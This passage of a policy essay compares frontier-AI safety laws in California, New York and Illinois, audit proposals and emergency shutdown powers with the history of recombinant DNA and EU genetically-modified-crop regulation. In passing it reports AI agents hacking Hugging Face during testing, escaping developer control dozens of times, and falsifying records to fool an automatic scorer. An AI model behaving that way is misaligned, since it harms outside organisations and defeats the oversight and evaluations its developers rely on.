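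The absence of a catastrophe is weak statistical evidence that the risk is low. If the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents each had the same independent chance of turning into a disaster, four incidents without one would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a chance as high as 53% per incident. The true figure is probably far lower, but the reason to think so is what the agents were doing, not the number of incidents.

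Learning from small harms is a reasonable strategy if they come before large ones and somebody acts on them. OpenAI's agents showed warning signs for about six weeks, but the company did not understand them until another organisation had suffered the damage. In June, its staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI learned from the incident and, among other changes, adopted a precautionary rule for the most severe alerts: staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

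## State laws that require safety reports and audits

OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute rule and can change it. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that require the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state. The laws apply to a developer once it trains a model above a compute threshold, whether or not anyone has found the model dangerous. That threshold is precautionary, but the laws mostly require developers to provide evidence and restrict very little of what they may build or release.

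### The California report's advice

California's approach comes from the report on frontier AI policy that Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill and summed up their advice as "trust but verify". They reasoned that the state can let developers design their own safety practices because developers know far more about their models than officials do. But the state should require developers to publish information about those practices and ensure that independent experts can check it. Developers had not always given evaluators enough access voluntarily. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, notes that METR reported getting only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024.

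Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers setting thresholds to decide first what they want a rule to achieve and then choose a measure that fits. They also wanted a procedure for updating the threshold and, if necessary, replacing the measure. According to Jackson, the California report recommends considering a model's risk evaluations and its "downstream footprint", roughly how widely people use it, as well as its size. This partly addresses Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models.

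### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Scott Wiener, who also sponsored SB 1047, left the earlier bill's third-party audits out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

The law calls anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties:

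- Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use, how they reduce the risks and how they take account of national and international standards. They must review it at least once a year.
- Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report on what the model can and cannot do. Large developers must include the results of their safety assessments.
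- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set in writing, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.
- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and these employees can sue if they do.

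According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for false statements about compliance. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one such fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be €15 million. A company that breaks its published framework also risks its reputation, which may matter more than the fine.

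The revenue condition exempts small companies from the most demanding duties, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded laboratory that has not yet released a product may have almost no revenue, so it would not have to publish a framework or report on its internal use of models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never sold. The law covers OpenAI because of its other income, but a new company with a similar model might be exempt from these duties.

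The whistleblower protection is also limited. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work.

### New York and Illinois

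New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. According to Hochul's announcement, they must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, a fifth of the time California usually allows. She also announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

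Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Developers have until 2028 to prepare.

| Law | Enacted | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Faster incident reports and a dedicated state office |
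| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly independent audits, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |

The three states' laws are similar enough that *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That description is only partly right, because no AI model had caused a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes when California passed it, so the state singled out these companies based on a forecast.

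### What the first year produced

The Hugging Face attack in July was an early test of whether SB 53 would produce useful evidence. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some agents had falsified their records, but METR found that they did so to fool an automatic scorer.

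SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident that became the year's best-known warning about loss of control. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to gather evidence, because regulators learn most from incidents that could have been much worse. The EU's rules did better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the same incident reportable under them, but warns that future incidents may not be.

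The public cannot yet tell what California has learned from the incidents that companies did report. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary, without identifying details, in 2027. Until then the public cannot see how many reports the office has received, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the state to notice patterns.

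SB 53's published frameworks have had a more visible effect. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and failed to do so. The allegation remains unproven, but a rival or a journalist does not need access to a model to compare a developer's commitments with what it has published.

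Much of the new evidence about OpenAI's agents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the company on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports his allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

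Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court order to change how the company tests its agents would matter much more. Like the federal case law that applicants can use against biased hiring software, these older laws allow the state to act where its AI law has a gap, but only after the event.

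A review of SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which the political scientist Scott Singer led, calls the law a critical first step. Its authors see evidence-generating rules as a way out of the evidence dilemma, and they point out that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented. They would have California:

- strengthen the organisations that evaluate models;
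- ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government;
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The review also describes some early choices as hard to undo, such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. Its authors know the law well, but some are not neutral. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the review's advisers has joined OpenAI. Another author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

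OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, wants SB 53 to cover more. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach an outside organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such conduct closely matches the July attack. A company's support for a rule against a failure it has just suffered is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the company would support rules against other failures.

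### What a frontier audit would examine

Safety reports that companies write about themselves may not be true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check them and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The alternative is a regular audit with access to confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed design. Its authors include Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who took different positions in the earlier dispute over evidence, though not every author endorses every claim. Several others work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which could gain business from the proposal.

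Their auditors would verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its hardware, security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. An audit of this scope could have examined the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

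Because some audits justify more confidence than others, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company.
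- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. The difference matters, as METR found when OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was incomplete. The two upper levels may be even harder to reach than the design suggests, because an auditor now has to consider whether a company's AI agents, as well as its managers, are being deceptive.

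For a thorough audit, a developer would give auditors access to its training process, the internals of its models and its records of how it allocates computing power, and let them interview staff. It could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and companies considering a takeover already work under similar arrangements.

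An audit can also go out of date within days. If a developer changes its main model every two months and the auditor examines one version a year, the findings describe the current model for only two months in twelve. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the rest continuously. This is a good answer to the complaint that audits lag behind models, but it would cost much more than a yearly audit.

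### Defining the frontier by performance

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Unlike a compute threshold fixed by law, this definition changes as the best models improve, and it can include a model that performs well after relatively little training.

The difference can be large. Suppose the best model today took 10^27 FLOP to train, that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Last year's best model then took a quarter of 10^27 FLOP. A developer could match it today with

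10^27 ÷ 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That model would be on the frontier by performance but below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

The performance definition has drawbacks too. Someone has to choose the tests and keep them hard enough to tell models apart, and a developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will qualify. Models also drop out of the definition as others improve, even though a model that can help with a cyberattack remains just as dangerous after others surpass it. A state could use compute to decide who must register before training and performance to decide who needs a full audit. This would fit the California report's advice to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule.

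### Compliance with whose rules?

An audit can show that a company follows its own framework without showing that its models are safe. Suppose a company promises that five specialists will spend a week trying to make each new model help with a cyberattack. An auditor can check the specialists' contracts and notes and report that the company kept its promise. That report would not establish whether a week is long enough or whether the specialists tried the right attacks, which is far harder to determine.

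SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but lets them decide most of the content. A company that promises little can comply more easily than one that makes specific, demanding promises. If the Midas Project is right about OpenAI, the company got into trouble because it had made a definite promise. The law lets developers revise their frameworks, and lawyers may advise them to make the next versions vaguer.

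Compliance audits are still useful because they can reveal gaps such as OpenAI's failure to apply its monitors to dangerous-capability tests. A competent outsider can also verify many of the claims companies make about security without settling any scientific dispute. But it would be a mistake to present a favourable compliance audit as a certificate of safety. New York City's bias audits have a similar limitation, since an employer can comply fully while publishing a bad result.

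If auditors in Illinois check only whether a developer followed its safety framework, the state will learn more about whether companies are honest than about whether their precautions work.

### Who audits, and who pays

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them in detail.

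From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organisations".

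Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. They still have an incentive to do so, because an audit can help limit their liability for harm. This could increase demand for audits before any state requires them, but it also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Without faster action, California's register would have opened after Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Newsom also asked for advice on placing evaluators inside AI companies, checking their safety frameworks independently and shutting down dangerous models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of these ideas were in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

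The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what it calls super intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it or rejects its auditor's findings risks only embarrassment. If the companies keep to it, auditors will gain experience before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

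Auditors' dependence on their clients is harder to fix than their lack of experience. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators' contracts with the companies they examine can create a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

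Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies cannot shop around, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. These measures are sensible, but waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. The frontier companies employ many of the people who understand these systems best, and Wiblin, who advocates stricter rules, concedes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that there are not yet enough evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

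### California's proposals for state standards

The state's advisers answered several of these objections in November with the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), its central proposal is that the state, not the companies, should set minimum safety standards. Licensed organisations would test whether companies comply during training, development and release. According to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could stop further development of a model until they did.

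Several other proposals address weaknesses that the first year exposed:

- Companies would report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and the usual deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.
- State officials might assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would not depend on the companies for work.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Auditors would give the state their full findings, without redactions.

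The advisers also want officials to have emergency powers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a model's immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court. The European Commission described this kind of provisional restriction in 2000, but the California proposal requires stronger evidence because a shutdown is so drastic.

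Another proposal would let the state limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This goes well beyond process rules, because the state would restrict the use of compute rather than just use it to identify which companies to watch. The limit would rest on a forecast, since the feared acceleration has not happened. The advisers would first have companies report how they divide their computing power, which is much easier to defend. When governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report, he endorsed standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but, as Wiblin notes, did not mention the cap.

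State-set standards would stop companies from judging themselves by their own standards, but a minimum standard written in 2027 may be out of date by the time a court enforces it. California's plan is meant to avoid this by having the state set the goals and the licensed organisations turn them into test procedures. The state would depend on those organisations to keep the procedures demanding, which is another reason to settle who chooses and pays them.

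Federal opposition is the remaining obstacle. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. His administration argues for a single national policy, and complying with fifty different laws would waste a lot of a company's effort. But the three states' laws are similar so far, which weakens that argument. An executive order cannot override state law on its own, and Congress has not passed a national law to replace the states' laws. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to do so soon and expects companies to go to court instead, arguing that California has restricted free speech, regulated beyond its borders or denied them due process.

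None of the November proposals is law. The legislature returned on 7 December, and a law it passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could bring the date forward with a two-thirds vote or in a special session.

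## Genetic engineering in the laboratory and the field

No AI rule is old enough to show how governments loosen a precaution that turns out to be too strict, but rules on genetic engineering go back fifty years. In the 1970s, American scientists and officials restricted laboratory work with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, but eased many of the restrictions within about five years. The European Union adopted strict rules for genetically modified crops in 1990 and did not substantially relax them until 2026.

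### The pause of 1974

The laboratory dispute began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning in 1971. He was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA, and he considered putting the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

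Nobody had evidence that such work had hurt anyone. Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and experts who met in January 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received it. Scientists were alarmed instead by how powerful the technique had become. At a conference that June, they learned that an enzyme could cut DNA so that pieces from different sources would stick together. They asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and Berg chaired the committee it set up.

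In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one type gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

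About 150 scientists from 13 countries attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without strict categories of restriction. On the last morning, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement. Only four or five people voted against it, and the pause ended after about seven months.

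### Matching containment to estimated risk

The meeting replaced the pause with a graded system. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: researchers should design containment into every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement described four levels of containment.

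| Level | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria | Copying unidentified pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria |
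| High | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | Some work that makes a dangerous human germ resistant to more antibiotics |

Researchers were to postpone a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The 10-litre limit was a proxy for danger, much as a compute threshold is.

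The participants had little evidence for these assignments. In Fredrickson's view, the working group on DNA from animals and other complex organisms matched containment conditions to its hazard classes arbitrarily. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and described the levels as interim. Their statement called for yearly reassessment and for research on unanswered questions, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors.

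The meeting's most useful idea was to weaken the bacteria themselves. The NIH later required that no more than about one cell in 100 million of a suitably weakened strain could keep the added DNA alive outside the laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that a million bacteria escape in one experiment out of 1,000. With such a strain, the expected number of survivors per escape is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01,

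so bacteria would escape and survive in only about one experiment in 100,000. An ordinary strain might survive nearly every escape, or once in 1,000 experiments. Berg and colleagues insisted that scientists test a weakened strain rigorously before relying on it.

### How the NIH relaxed its guidelines

The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. In June 1976 it issued full guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory containment. It first relaxed the guidelines substantially in a revision released in December 1978 and effective the following month, mainly by easing containment for work with *E. coli*.

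Several kinds of evidence supported looser rules. Researchers usually worked with a strain called K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. At Asilomar, two British scientists had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that year that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria can't process, so a bacterium given a random piece of animal DNA would rarely make a working animal protein. In January 1978 virus experts meeting at Ascot, England, advised that the rules for viral DNA could be looser too.

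The NIH also paid for experiments to look for hazards. In the best-known experiment, scientists put DNA from a virus that infects mice into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. In *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the National Library of Medicine points out that three decades of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced an epidemic. That record might mean that the work was harmless or that the containment succeeded. The experiments were stronger evidence because they could distinguish between the two.

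According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revised guidelines also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should bear the burden of proof. Until then, researchers had needed to justify doing without them. The NIH went on revising the guidelines about every three months.

The NIH could revise the guidelines often because they were not law, and Fredrickson, its director at the time, preferred guidelines partly for that reason. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979 but passed none of them. Scientists still had good reason to comply with the guidelines, since the NIH could withdraw their grants. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency that paid for most of the research should not also regulate it. This was a reasonable concern, because an agency that wants research to succeed may relax its rules too readily.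 In this case, later evidence supported the NIH's decision to relax them.

### What the meeting left out

Berg chose the scientists who came to Asilomar, almost all of them molecular biologists. An activist group, Science for the People, argued in an open letter that the profession could not regulate itself wisely without the public, and asked for a longer pause. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that the public, which paid for the research, would insist on having a say.

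*Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, took up recombinant DNA research in 1976, just as the NIH issued its guidelines. Council members treated the laboratories as a local public health issue and set up a committee to inspect them. In 1978 the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, had lay members added to the NIH's own advisory committee. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, doubted that they could follow the science but later decided that they had helped calm the dispute.

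The Asilomar organisers also limited the discussion to accidental harm, and the published statement does not mention weapons. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Containment rules like Asilomar's do little against a government or group that wants to create a dangerous organism. The statement's ban on the riskiest experiments might at most slow such a group down, if it needed help from ordinary laboratories. Evidence that accidents were unlikely therefore justified looser containment, but it had no bearing on the risk of deliberate misuse.

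### Two tests for the same maize

Once genetically engineered plants left the laboratory, regulators had to decide which ones needed special approval. They could base that decision on how breeders made a plant (a process trigger) or on the traits of the finished plant (a product trigger). The EU adopted a process trigger, while the United States decided in 1986 to rely mainly on existing laws about products, such as food and pesticides.

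Bt maize needs approval in both the EU and the United States, but for different reasons. A gene from a soil bacterium makes the plant produce a toxin that kills the caterpillars of the corn borer, a common pest. In the EU, the law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) covers Bt maize because developers inserted a gene. They must submit a risk assessment and obtain an authorisation, which they must renew at least every ten years. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews the toxin because it acts as a pesticide. The Food and Drug Administration consults the developer about food safety, and the Department of Agriculture considers whether the plant could harm other plants.

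The two triggers differ most when breeders can make the same change in different ways. Suppose altering one of maize's own genes gives it deeper roots and helps it survive drought. A breeder might make this change by exposing seeds to radiation and keeping the useful mutants, or by editing the gene with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The table compares the special approvals each plant needs, leaving aside the ordinary rules for new seed varieties.

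| Maize | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bt maize with an inserted bacterial gene | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation | Review of the toxin as a pesticide, and other checks |
| Deeper roots through CRISPR | GMO authorisation | Verification, then treatment as a conventional plant | Usually none |
| Deeper roots through radiation | None | None | None |
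| Herbicide tolerance through CRISPR | GMO authorisation | GMO authorisation | Usually none for the plant, but the use of the herbicide needs approval |

The second and third plants could be identical, yet current EU law treats them differently. Radiation may also cause many other mutations that the breeder doesn't know about. Martin Pýcha, who heads a Czech farmers' association, called this situation paradoxical in iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*. A defender of the EU's approach could point to decades of radiation breeding without apparent harm. That record is a reason to trust the method, but it provides little evidence about a particular new trait, and a rule triggered by the breeding process misses risky traits produced by exempt methods.

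American regulation of engineered plants has depended partly on how they were made, not just on the finished product. For decades, the Department of Agriculture often claimed authority over a plant because its developer had used DNA from a plant pest, typically the bacterium that carried the new gene into the plant's cells. In 2020 the department adopted a rule that focused more on the plant's traits, but a federal court struck it down in December 2024.

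A product trigger also works only if sellers respect the limits of an approval. In 1998 American regulators approved StarLink, a type of Bt maize, for animal feed but not for people, because they could not rule out that its toxin would cause allergies. Farmers and grain handlers did not keep it separate from maize meant for people, and two years later it turned up in taco shells. Companies had to recall hundreds of products, though government scientists found no evidence that StarLink had caused the allergic reactions consumers reported.

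### The European halt and the trade ruling

In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although no law required it to. Several governments declared in June 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food supply, and applications stalled. Public trust in food regulators was low after "mad cow" disease, which had spread to people through beef. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) reports that critics spoke of "Frankenstein foods" and feared allergies, the escape of genes into other plants, and more corporate control over farmers.

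The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, before the trade panel ruled. In 2006, the panel found that the EU had operated an undeclared general halt to approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay" in its own procedures. It also ruled against national bans in six countries. Under the agreement on food safety and plant health, a government may take provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment. The panel concluded that the EU's own scientific committees had been able to assess these products, so the bans did not qualify as provisional measures.

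The panel objected to the EU endlessly postponing decisions. It did not rule on whether genetically modified food is safe, or forbid the EU to require approval before sale. The ruling supports the European Commission's own account of precaution from 2000, which treats precautionary measures as provisional. The EU had a formal procedure for reviewing the evidence, but governments could stop it from reaching a decision.

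The ruling did little to bring the crops to European fields. One type of Bt maize, approved in 1998, is still the only genetically modified crop that EU farmers grow commercially. In 2015 the EU let governments ban approved crops on grounds other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and more than half of them did so. In the Czech Republic, Bt maize disappeared without a ban. Farmers there began growing it in 2005, but iDNES.cz reports that the area gradually fell to zero because of the paperwork.

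### Evidence of safety and the cost of delay

Large reviews have found no general danger in genetic engineering. In 2010 the European Commission summarised more than 130 EU-funded research projects, carried out over 25 years by more than 500 independent research groups, and concluded that genetically modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated difference in risk to human health between the genetically engineered crops then on sale and conventional ones.

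The American review also identified a serious agricultural problem. Weeds evolved resistance where farmers relied heavily on one herbicide and crops that tolerate it. This can happen whether breeders produced the tolerance by inserting a gene or by older methods, which is a reason to regulate traits and farming practices. The review recommended that regulators choose plants for safety testing by how new and potentially hazardous their characteristics are, not by how breeders made them. Its conclusion about health covered only existing crops, and a future crop with a new protein could still cause an allergy.

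If the EU's restrictions were largely a false alarm, they harmed farmers and consumers by depriving them of the crops' benefits. Estimates of those benefits depend heavily on assumptions. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim calculated in 2022 that if the EU grew existing genetically modified crops as widely as the United States does, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to about 7.5% of the emissions of EU farming. Most of this reduction depends on the assumption that higher yields in Europe would lead farmers elsewhere to clear less land. If they cleared the land anyway, for other crops, most of the reduction would disappear.

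Another well-known estimate concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, a nutrient that many poor children lack. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that ten years of delay in India had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that the rice had not been ready for farmers, partly because its yields were too low. If the losses were spread evenly over the decade, but the rice would have become available five years later than Wesseler and Zilberman assumed, the estimate falls to 700,000 years. If also only half as many people would have eaten it, the estimate falls to 350,000, a quarter of the original. That is still a large loss, but the EU's rules would be responsible for only some of it, since India made its own decision.

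### New rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing made it harder to defend regulating organisms by how they are made. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 GMO law also covers organisms made with newer methods of mutation. National governments asked the European Commission for a study in 2019. The Commission delivered it in 2021 and proposed new rules for gene-edited plants in 2023. Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The new regulation applies from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the ruling, and the Commission confirms that the old rules cover these plants until then.

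The regulation covers plants that breeders make by changing existing DNA at a chosen place or by adding genes from plants that could naturally interbreed with the crop. It divides them into two groups, NGT-1 and NGT-2 (for "new genomic techniques"). An NGT-1 plant has a limited number and type of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the law treats the plant much like a conventional one. NGT-2 plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GMO rules, with some adaptations.

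Último Segundo puts the limit for NGT-1 at 20 genetic changes, while LM Neuquén's *Histórico giro en Europa* describes it as 20 pairs of DNA letters. The Commission's 2023 proposal included both limits, allowing up to 20 changes, none of which could insert or replace more than 20 letters. A plant with 21 harmless changes is no more dangerous than one with 20, so the limit, like the 10^25 FLOP threshold, is a convenient cutoff. LM Neuquén reports that the Commission may revise the limits as evidence accumulates.

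The criterion for NGT-1 is a rough measure of marginal risk, because it compares the edited plant with what breeders could already produce. But similarity doesn't guarantee safety, since ordinary breeding can also produce harmful plants. At Parliament's request, lawmakers excluded from NGT-1 any plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide, however few changes it contains. The regulation therefore uses both triggers, with the method determining whether it applies and the finished plant's DNA and traits determining how strict the duties are.

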